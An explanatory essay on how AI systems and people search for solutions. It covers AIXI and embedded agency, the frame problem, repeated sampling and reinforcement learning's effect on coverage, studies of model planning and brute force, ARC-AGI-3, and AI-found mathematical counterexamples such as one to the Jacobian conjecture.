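AIXI exchanges actions and observations with its world but isn't part of it. Real agents are part of their world, and researchers call the problems this creates embedded agency. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one such problem that arises even with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can describe, and no program can describe AIXI itself, so if its world contains another AIXI, it never considers the true description of that world. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory lets an agent reason about worlds that contain agents like itself.

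Real machines also have too little memory to model their surroundings exactly. If ten identical robots work in a warehouse, one robot would need nine times its own memory just to store the contents of the others' memories, and more to record the shelves. An exact model of the warehouse would also have to include the robot itself, along with its model of the warehouse.

A short program can describe a very large world, so a model doesn't have to list every detail. But an agent may not have time to work out what the program predicts. For example, the rule for the Turing machine Antihydra fits on one line, yet nobody has proved whether the machine ever halts. An embedded agent therefore has to plan with a simplified model, as people do in mazes.

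Bennett goes further in his objection to AIXI, arguing that it is pointless to rate an agent's software separately from its body and surroundings, because the same software can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in.

### Small worlds and large worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated a decision with the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

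| Option | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage called a simplified description like this a small world. At the extreme of his theory, people would choose a single plan for their whole lives, covering everything that might happen. He thought this was absurd, and that people couldn't plan even a picnic that way. Gigerenzer and other researchers now use the term "large world" for situations in which people don't know all the options, outcomes or probabilities.

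A program could compare all six outcomes in the table and choose the best option. But it would never consider putting the egg in water to see if it floats, as old eggs tend to do, because that test isn't in the table.

A machine can list all its options if it describes them in small enough units. A machine that communicates by text could, in principle, list every message of 1,000 letters and spaces, of which there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹. One of them might be the ideal apology to an angry friend, but the list is far too long to search, and the machine has no checker to recognise the right message. It could shorten the list by using larger units, such as "apologise", "explain" and "wait a day". Bennett similarly concludes that search is practical only at higher levels of abstraction, with a small number of symbols or well-defined parts. But something other than the search has to supply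 these units, and the machine would then consider only what they can express.

### Dreyfus on zeroing in

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research in the 1960s and 1970s for neglecting how people decide what to consider. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he discussed a chess player who thought aloud during a game. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, then worked through moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He argued that programs could only count out, whereas people use their sense of the whole position to zero in.

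In chess, programs could make up for this by counting out many more alternatives. Dreyfus himself lost a game to the program MacHack in 1967. His argument is stronger outside games. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, past results and jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. People can see that such facts matter when they learn of them, even though nobody could have listed them all in advance.

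### The frame problem and Dennett's robots

A machine with a huge store of facts would still have to work out which ones matter at the moment. In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a technical version of this difficulty, which they called the frame problem. A program that reasons in logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Painting a chair, for example, doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the program might need nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found compact ways to express the rule that a fact stays the same unless something changes it. Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of deciding what is relevant, which those methods don't solve.

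In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has that information but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it.

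The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just deduced that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on the next consequence, when the bomb explodes. They teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes again while this robot is still standing outside the room, ruling out thousands of irrelevant consequences one at a time.

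Dennett's third robot has to examine each consequence before ignoring it, so it saves no work, whereas alpha-beta pruning can skip a whole branch at once. A faster computer wouldn't solve the robot's problem, because even a simple action has endless consequences.

### Making a large problem smaller

People usually avoid this trap by dealing with the most restrictive part of a problem first. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) gives the example of planning a trip to a grocery store. A busy person first looks for free time and can leave the choice of store for later, because one is usually nearby. Frozen food has to get home quickly, so the person picks a time just before going home, and then a store on the way.

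Suppose the week has 70 half-hour slots, and there are 12 stores with five routes to each. That makes 70 × 12 × 5 = 4,200 possible plans. Someone who chooses the time first, then the store and then the route considers only 70 + 12 + 5 = 87 options.

The post describes problem relaxation, in which a planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to guide the search for a full plan. In a maze, for example, the planner can ignore the walls and first try the paths that end closest to the exit in a straight line.

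Relaxation can also make sound pruning possible. Suppose a program has found a 12-kilometre route and is checking another that has already covered 5 kilometres and is still 8 kilometres from the destination in a straight line. The second route must be at least 13 kilometres long, so the program can safely drop it. Similarly, if the shopper has no free time all week, no choice of store or route can make the trip possible.

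Johnswentworth argues that relaxation lets an agent produce new heuristics for new problems, and that many of these depend more on the agent's surroundings than on its goal. Someone with little free time can start by finding a slot in the calendar whether they want to shop, exercise or see a film. This helps explain how people can cope with such varied tasks. It also suggests that their heuristics may fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

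One commenter doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because the planner must already have divided the problem into sensible parts, and added that even a computer looking for an open store has to go through a database of stores. Johnswentworth replied that trying possibilities works well for small problems, and that most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones. This answers the point about databases, but doesn't explain how the planner identifies which constraints it can ignore. Dennett's first robot also simplified its problem, by considering only how to move a wagon, and so ignored the bomb.

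Large language models learn some of this judgement from text. People who write about a bomb on a wagon usually discuss the bomb rather than the colour of the walls, and a model that learns to predict their writing can learn to focus on the bomb too. The model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it can't derive and reject every irrelevant consequence first. This is evidence against the idea that machines can only count out alternatives one by one, though it supports Dreyfus's view that explicit lists of facts and rules wouldn't be enough.

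For Genewein and colleagues, training a large model on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. In theory, much of AIXI's work could go into predicting what will happen. They also describe a possible "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, a model could miss the same things people do. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how serious this barrier is.

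### Options that someone has to try

Even unlimited computation can't reveal a fact that the agent has no evidence about. Suppose AIXI has to open a lock with a random four-digit code. It can consider every possible world, but 10,000 of them differ only in the code, so it has to try codes on the lock. It will need about 5,000 tries on average, like a thief who tries the codes in order. At five seconds per try, that takes about seven hours.

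Hutter therefore distinguishes how much data an agent needs from how much computation it needs. AIXI needs little data, but it does need some. Genewein and colleagues include real time among the fundamental limits on superintelligence. If nobody can simulate a process precisely enough, as with many organisms and economies, experiments on it take as long as the process itself. Digital researchers that think much faster than people would still have to wait for results, although they might need fewer experiments if they chose better hypotheses.

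Suppose a farmer is considering 20 changes, such as sowing earlier or using a different fertiliser. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to combine them. With 1,000 plots and one harvest a year, trying every combination once would take about 1,049 years. A statistician could estimate the effects of all 20 changes with 24 plots by assuming that each change's effect doesn't depend on the others. If two changes help only when the farmer makes both, this experiment may miss the benefit. A computer could test all the combinations quickly in a simulation, but its evaluations can be wrong for real crops.

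Trying something can also be fatal. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It has no chance to learn from the mistake, and its reward is zero from then on. He concludes that such a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities to survive while it learns. Animals rely on reflexes and innate behaviour for this, and people also have years of protected childhood.

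## Do language models search exhaustively?

Like the translation networks that Stahlberg and Byrne studied, a large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned in training. It can't list every possible answer because there are far too many. But someone can use it to search more widely through repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and keeping any answer that turns out to be right.

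### How far repeated sampling reaches

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts will include at least one success 63 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, even 10,000 attempts have only a one-in-100,000 chance of including a success, and reaching 63 percent takes a billion attempts. At ten seconds each, those would take one copy of the model 317 years.

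Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of a given number of attempts is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured it systematically across several models and kinds of task. Before that, DeepMind's AlphaCode had made up to a million attempts at each problem in programming contests.

| Model | Task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many |
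|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing problems in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Maths problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

On the software task, the best system at the time solved 43 percent of the problems with a single attempt at each. A weaker model beat that score just by making more attempts.

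Coverage often grew steadily with every tenfold increase in attempts. This can happen because problems differ in difficulty, and more attempts solve problems on which the model is less likely to succeed. If a model has a 10 percent chance per attempt on half the problems and a 0.01 percent chance on the rest, one attempt at each problem solves about 5 percent of them, 100 attempts solve about 50 percent and 10,000 solve about 82 percent.

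The paper's title refers to the monkeys typing at random that also inspired the name of the British Museum algorithm. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. In practice, which problems a model can solve depends on what it has learned. They suspect the Pythia models solved no programming problems because their training data contained too little code.

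Repeated sampling also can't prove that a problem has no solution. If a model fails 10,000 times, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.03 percent, since a higher chance would have produced a success at least 95 percent of the time. But the problem may still have a solution that the model almost never produces. And without a checker, some other method has to pick the right answer out of the samples. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of maths problems that one model solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the share for which the best automatic method chose the right answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

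### Does reinforcement learning widen a model's reach?

Developers can also train a model so that each attempt is more likely to succeed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more probable. This might teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only help it find answers it could already reach in fewer attempts.

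*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

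Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the chance that it solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Given 256 attempts, it solves each problem 92 percent of the time. Training then raises its single-attempt chance to 50 percent on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01 percent on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1 to 25 percent. But the model now solves the second problem only 2.5 percent of the time in 256 attempts, so average coverage falls from 92 to 51 percent.

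Yue and colleagues also found that the original model gave a high probability to solutions its trained version had written, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more efficiently without giving it new ways to reason. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did increase coverage.

The original models could have caught up by guessing, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school maths problems, the original model had given at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning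 in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound, and reports that an original model often reached right answers by flawed reasoning. Both findings can be true, because a model that usually guesses may still reason correctly once in a hundred attempts. But an original model would need more attempts to catch up if only right answers with sound reasoning counted.

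Some of the reported reversals may be noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points while its coverage with 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be one problem.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) looked for clear statistical evidence that a trained model did better than its original version with few attempts but worse with many. Only one of nine publicly available models met this standard, and it no longer did after Yang corrected for the number of models tested. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparisons. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model reached the limit in 30.6 percent of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2 percent, and nearly all unfinished answers counted as wrong.

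Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new problems. Two small trained models still fell behind their original model, at some point between 11 and 63 attempts. Two larger ones showed no clear loss.

The losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of problems that the original model could sometimes solve and the trained model never did. In one case, the original model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the problems it had lost, a trained model usually repeated the same wrong answer, and in most cases it still failed when Yang supplied as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution for it to continue. Even thousands more attempts may not be enough for the trained model to solve these problems.

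### Problems that come within reach

In other experiments, reinforcement learning did more than speed up a search. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented programming puzzles for *RL Grokking Recipe*, based on an old computer game about sorting robots and written in a language no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model because there were no successes to reinforce.

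The researchers then rewarded the model for each test that its program passed. After this warm-up they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent. Partial credit helps a search as a click from each correct dial would help someone guess a lock's combination. With four ten-digit dials, they would need at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. In another set of tasks, the trained models coped well with harder versions and new combinations of what they had learned, but did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

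A single final reward can sometimes be enough. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on an artificial language in which it replaces strings of letters with single letters. They knew every rule, so they could tell whether each step was valid. Suppose the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The model can then reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a", or jump straight to "a". This jump is a valid shortcut, but no example in the model's first round of training had used a shortcut.

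Solving the harder problems with ordinary steps took more than the 256 tokens allowed for an answer. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, and it reused the shortcuts it had found. This result is better evidence of a new method than a coverage figure, because the researchers could see what the model was doing. However, the original model might have solved more problems with a higher token limit.

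The gains have been smaller in more realistic tasks. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original had not, and failed one that the original had solved. The counts were the same on 100 questions where the two searches didn't depend on each other. In pure mathematics, which the training left out, the trained model gained three and lost three.

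*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its experiments, reinforcement learning extended a model's reach only on tasks that earlier training had barely covered, and only if the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues mostly used ordinary maths and programming, which models see a lot of in their initial training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise says that the outcome depends on the model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a project that trained a model for unusually long. The model's reach kept growing on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others.

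Part of the disagreement is about whether "reach" means being able to produce a solution at all or producing one within a practical number of attempts. A model that fails 1,024 times might succeed on attempt 10 billion, but a developer who can run only a thousand attempts would reasonably say that training made the problem solvable. In either case, training helped by changing where the model searches, without making the search exhaustive.

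### Planning in a board game

Several recent studies compare how language models and people search. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study human planning. They could read the full text that 14 of the models wrote before each move, and they used another model to turn this text into a tree of the moves it mentioned.

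On average, the longest line in a tree was between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, compared with an estimated four to six for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves.

The models' choices also seemed to depend little on most of the look-ahead they wrote down. Chen and colleagues predicted each model's choice in two ways, by scoring the position right after each first move or by working back from the ends of the lines as minimax does. When the two predictions differed, the first alone was right 1,236 times and the second alone 512 times. The researchers then deleted parts of what three models had written and had them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns. When they restored only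 the passages about its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5 percent of turns, and restoring the longer lines made little further difference.

Checking every first move is a small exhaustive search, since the board has only 36 squares. From an empty board, there are 1.4 million possible sequences of four moves. The models that did best were therefore closer to exhaustive on the first move, but far from exhaustive on later moves.

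Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is imperfect, because the human figure comes from a program fitted to people's moves, while the models' figures come from their written reasoning. A model may also look ahead without writing anything down, as Leela's chess network seems to. The search trees come only from models whose full reasoning is public, which excludes GPT-5 and other proprietary systems that played in the tournament.

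### Insight and brute force in puzzles

*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 478 difficult maths and logic puzzles from a website. OpenAI's model o3 classified solutions as brute force if they went through possibilities until one worked, and as creative if they used an insight to avoid most of that work.

In one puzzle, the goal was to find a six-digit number. One clue involved adding the number to five rearrangements of it, with each digit appearing once in every position across the six numbers. The total is therefore 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, the digits add up to 23, so the total is 2,555,553. The published solution starts from this clue, which quickly leaves only a few candidates. But o3 used it last, so it had many more candidates to go through, and then wrote out all six numbers and added them up.

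Every model used brute force on some puzzles whose published solution didn't need it. The more capable models generally did so less often, and hints or an instruction to reason rigorously also reduced it. Models used brute force more often on puzzles where they couldn't accurately summarise the human solution, so some of them may have used it in place of an insight they lacked.

The study took its human solutions from the puzzle website instead of testing people, and someone who publishes a neat solution may have found it after much trial and error. The models are also from early 2025. Still, if greater ability came mainly from trying more possibilities, the strongest models should have relied on brute force the most.

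### Confirming that something is missing

Visual search gives a more direct sign of exhaustive checking. Someone who looks through items one by one for a target will find it after checking about half of them on average, but has to check them all to be sure it isn't there. Each extra item should therefore add about twice as much time when the target is absent as when it is present.

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) compared published human data with the behaviour of models that can read images. The task was to say whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Models don't have a reaction time in the sense that people do, so Wick counted the tokens each model wrote before answering.

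| Searcher | Cost of each extra item, target present | Cost of each extra item, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9 tokens | 0.07 tokens |

People took 2.8 times as long per item when the target was absent, which fits a thorough check. The models did the reverse. Wick suggests that the models may spend their effort confirming a target they have found and stop early when they are about to answer "no".

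But the difference isn't consistent. When the models looked for a T among Ls and all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 tokens per extra item if the T was absent and 3.8 if it was present. Humans also take longer per item when the target is absent. Claude wrote only three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters, and was always right.

Claude did much worse when it had to say whether a display of vertical bars contained a tilted one. When there was none, it answered correctly in 51 of 100 displays, no better than chance. On the same displays, GPT-5.5 was right every time but wrote more tokens than when it had to look for a vertical bar among tilted ones. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones.

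Token counts may miss much of the search, because a model processes the whole image before it writes anything and may compare many items at that stage. Wick's study is also small, with 25 trials for each type of display, and it did not fix how much Claude wrote. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models sometimes check items differently from people than that they never check every item.

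### ARC-AGI and the cost of trying everything

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Early entrants solved some of these puzzles by brute force. Their programs tried combinations of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or filling in a shape, and kept those that worked on all the examples. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles this way. With 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step combinations, which a computer can get through, but 10²⁰ ten-step combinations, which are too many to try. A combination can also fit the examples by chance and fail on the new grid.

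ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, makes brute force much less useful. It puts the AI in small game-like environments without instructions, where the AI has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. The score depends on how efficiently it does this compared with people, so wasted actions lower the score. Suppose an environment offers five actions and the shortest solution takes ten steps. There are about 9.8 million sequences of ten actions, and an AI that tried them one by one might succeed but would score almost nothing.

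People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI score was 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out and 30.2 percent in July, when the foundation tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. It scored 99.9 percent on a second harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing its working text. Only the first score can be fairly compared with other models' scores, but the second suggests that many of Astra's failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what it had learned rather than from exploring too little.

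These scores rule out one kind of exhaustive search, in which an AI tries everything in the environment. They don't measure how many possibilities a model considers before it acts. But to plan thoroughly, a model needs to know what its actions will do, and in ARC-AGI-3 it has to learn that from a few trials. A good score therefore requires it to guess well about what to try.

The most capable language models are thus heuristic searchers. They improve partly by making more attempts, but even thousands of attempts cover almost none of the possible answers, and training largely determines which answers the models try. They can, however, write and run programs that search exhaustively, as some did for the puzzles that Han and colleagues collected. If a correct program tests every candidate and finds no solution, that proves there is none. A model that reaches the same conclusion by reasoning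 may have missed a solution, just as Claude made a mistake when it saw tilted bars that weren't there.

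## What do recent AI results in mathematics and software show?

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was false. Alpöge found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models, after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. Mathematicians disagree about whether the result reflects good judgement or a search through many polynomials.

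### Three points with the same image

The conjecture is about maps that move points using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. One such map takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), so it moves (2, 1) to (2, 5). It is easy to undo, because the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²) puts every point back.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so someone who knows where a point ended up and roughly where it started can work out exactly where it started. For the map above, the determinant is 1 everywhere. Keller's conjecture is that if a polynomial map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it, which would mean that it never sends two points to the same place.

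The counterexample takes (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

| Point | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
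| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others published Lean proofs on the day of the announcement. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is true in one dimension and still open in two.

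### Could a blind search have found it?

The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map, because the map must satisfy far more conditions than it has coefficients. He gave the count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Each of the map's three coordinates is a polynomial of degree up to seven in three variables, which has 120 coefficients, so the map has 360. The determinant can have degree up to 18, and all its coefficients except the constant must be zero. Tao counts 1,299 such conditions, though his formula gives 1,329.

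When the formulas are multiplied out, the largest coefficient is 12. A program that tried every map with whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12 would have to test 25³⁶⁰ maps (about 10⁵⁰³), far more than Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe. Only 16 of the 360 coefficients are nonzero, but a program limited to maps with exactly 16 nonzero coefficients would still have to test about 3 × 10⁴⁹ of them, which would take 10³⁰ years at 10¹² a second.

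The number of conditions shows that choosing coefficients at random would fail, but it doesn't rule out a search through a well-chosen family of maps. Many maps meet all 1,329 conditions, such as those that leave x and y unchanged and add any polynomial in x and y to z, although these are easy to invert and so can't serve as counterexamples.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed. In a Mashable interview quoted in the Substack essay *Brute intelligence*, he said that AI would find any concise counterexample that people had missed because it was "a pain to search through all this stuff". According to The Week, he added that there are many polynomials, and that checking them is hard for people but not for machines.

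Ordinary algebra programs could check a single polynomial map quickly long before language models existed, but checking every map was never possible. If Fable found the counterexample by trial and error, it must have been trying maps from a promising family. Alpöge's announcement contained the formula but no account of the search, so it doesn't show how much Fable relied on trial and error.

Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation, which Tao retells. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, multiplying t − 1 by (t − 2)(t − 3) gives (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Two other pairs give the same product, with t − 2 or t − 3 as the linear factor, so the product alone doesn't determine the pair. But if the product changes slightly, someone who knows the original pair can identify the new one, because the root near 1 still belongs to the linear factor.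 Multiplication is therefore reversible near any such pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

A pair of this kind has five coefficients, two for the linear factor and three for the quadratic. One condition fixes their scale and a second restricts the product, which leaves three dimensions. The task is to choose the second condition so that three free coordinates describe all the remaining pairs. Up to symmetry there are only three choices, and one works. Tao checked this by calculation and writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

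The same counterexample is one of 10⁵⁰³ maps or one of three cases, depending on how the searcher describes the problem. Nearly all the difficulty is in thinking of multiplication. This explanation came after the formula, so Fable may have found the formula in a different way.

The explanation also came quickly. Mathew told Fortune that people could confirm the result was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Tao published his explanation of the counterexample the day that article appeared. Unlike the 200-terabyte colouring proof, the counterexample turned out to be well within human understanding.

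People may still have been prone to overlook the counterexample. Capable people had worked on the conjecture for 87 years, and the idea behind the counterexample uses nothing more advanced than multiplying polynomials. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture have a reason to try to prove it, which would have led them away from looking for a counterexample. But nobody has measured how much effort went into looking for counterexamples, so it is also possible that few people looked.

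### How people find proofs without much searching

Before language models had solved any famous problems, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* why people can find proofs at all. Mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, even though no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has one. If P ≠ NP, there isn't even a practical method for deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length.

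Gowers answered broadly that mathematicians look at only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than a proof must have. He wondered whether some short statements have bizarre proofs that contain no ideas and that nobody will ever discover because the search would take too long.

People also seem to backtrack remarkably little when looking for a proof. Gowers wanted to know how they prune the search so heavily, and he planned to write programs that did the same. His project would strongly discourage any search that a human mathematician wouldn't need. He thought that letting a program try "silly" options meant avoiding the central question.

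He was also interested in proofs that seem to depend on an idea from nowhere. After thinking hard about some of them, he had written plausible accounts of how a person might have come up with the idea. Tao's retelling of the Jacobian counterexample similarly tries to leave as few unexplained steps as possible.

Language models learned mathematics from text, without anyone first working out how people prune a search. On 12 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive. He had not necessarily expected to see one of them, about a Ramsey problem, in his lifetime. The problem is to find the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees three all linked to one another in the same colour, when every pair is linked in one of k colours.

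### Why so many counterexamples?

Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved involved a counterexample, or at least an example. The Ramsey result requires ways of colouring the links in very large groups that avoid such a trio. Another of the ten was the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite permutations can't closely approximate. An earlier OpenAI result disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Models could also prove difficult theorems, but Gowers judged most of these less remarkable than the best counterexamples.

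The reason can't simply be that models are good at proving statements that begin with "there is". Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. His theorem can be put in that form, since it says there is a number N beyond which every odd number is such a sum. But nobody would prove it by trying values of N, because the difficult part is showing that the three primes exist for every large odd number. Gowers therefore looked at how people search for examples and listed eight methods.

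He expected four of the methods to suit language models. A model can try standard examples one after another, choose an example at random, build one in stages, meeting one requirement at a time, or show that nearly every object of some kind would work. Wide knowledge and being able to make many attempts help with these methods.

Three other methods need more judgement. A mathematician can leave the object unspecified and work out what conditions it would have to satisfy, or try to prove that no example exists and see where the proof fails. They can also start with a guess that fails, find the fault and correct it. In each case they have to sense whether they are making progress, which Gowers calls having a "nose". Tao's route to the Jacobian counterexample looks more like these methods, because it starts with a map that has some of the required properties and adds restrictions until it has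 the rest. His route is a reconstruction, so it may not be how Fable found the counterexample. If Fable did find it in a similar way, the example counts against Gowers's explanation.

Gowers had better evidence from talking to experts and from his own use of ChatGPT. A solution often amazed experts at first, but they then decided that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it quite easily. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them. It also reported reducing the problem to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without any obvious progress.

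He gave two reasons why models might not develop a nose for promising paths on their own. First, published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models see few examples of mathematicians deciding what to abandon. Second, a model that can explore many unlikely paths has less need to learn which ones to skip. Its methods might already be very inefficient by human standards, and its speed and knowledge might be masking a combinatorial explosion.

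Gowers expected the models to improve very quickly, and didn't claim that they would never get past this. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method completely unlike any he had considered.

His tally describes the situation in August 2026. The two announcements in October about the exponential time hypothesis fit its pattern, since an algorithm that is faster than the hypothesis allows is a counterexample. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, carried a headline on 3 December about dual proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture. That conjecture says that certain polynomials have no short recipe for calculating them, so a proof has to rule out every possible short recipe. If AI systems found those proofs and the proofs are correct, the pattern has weakened since August.

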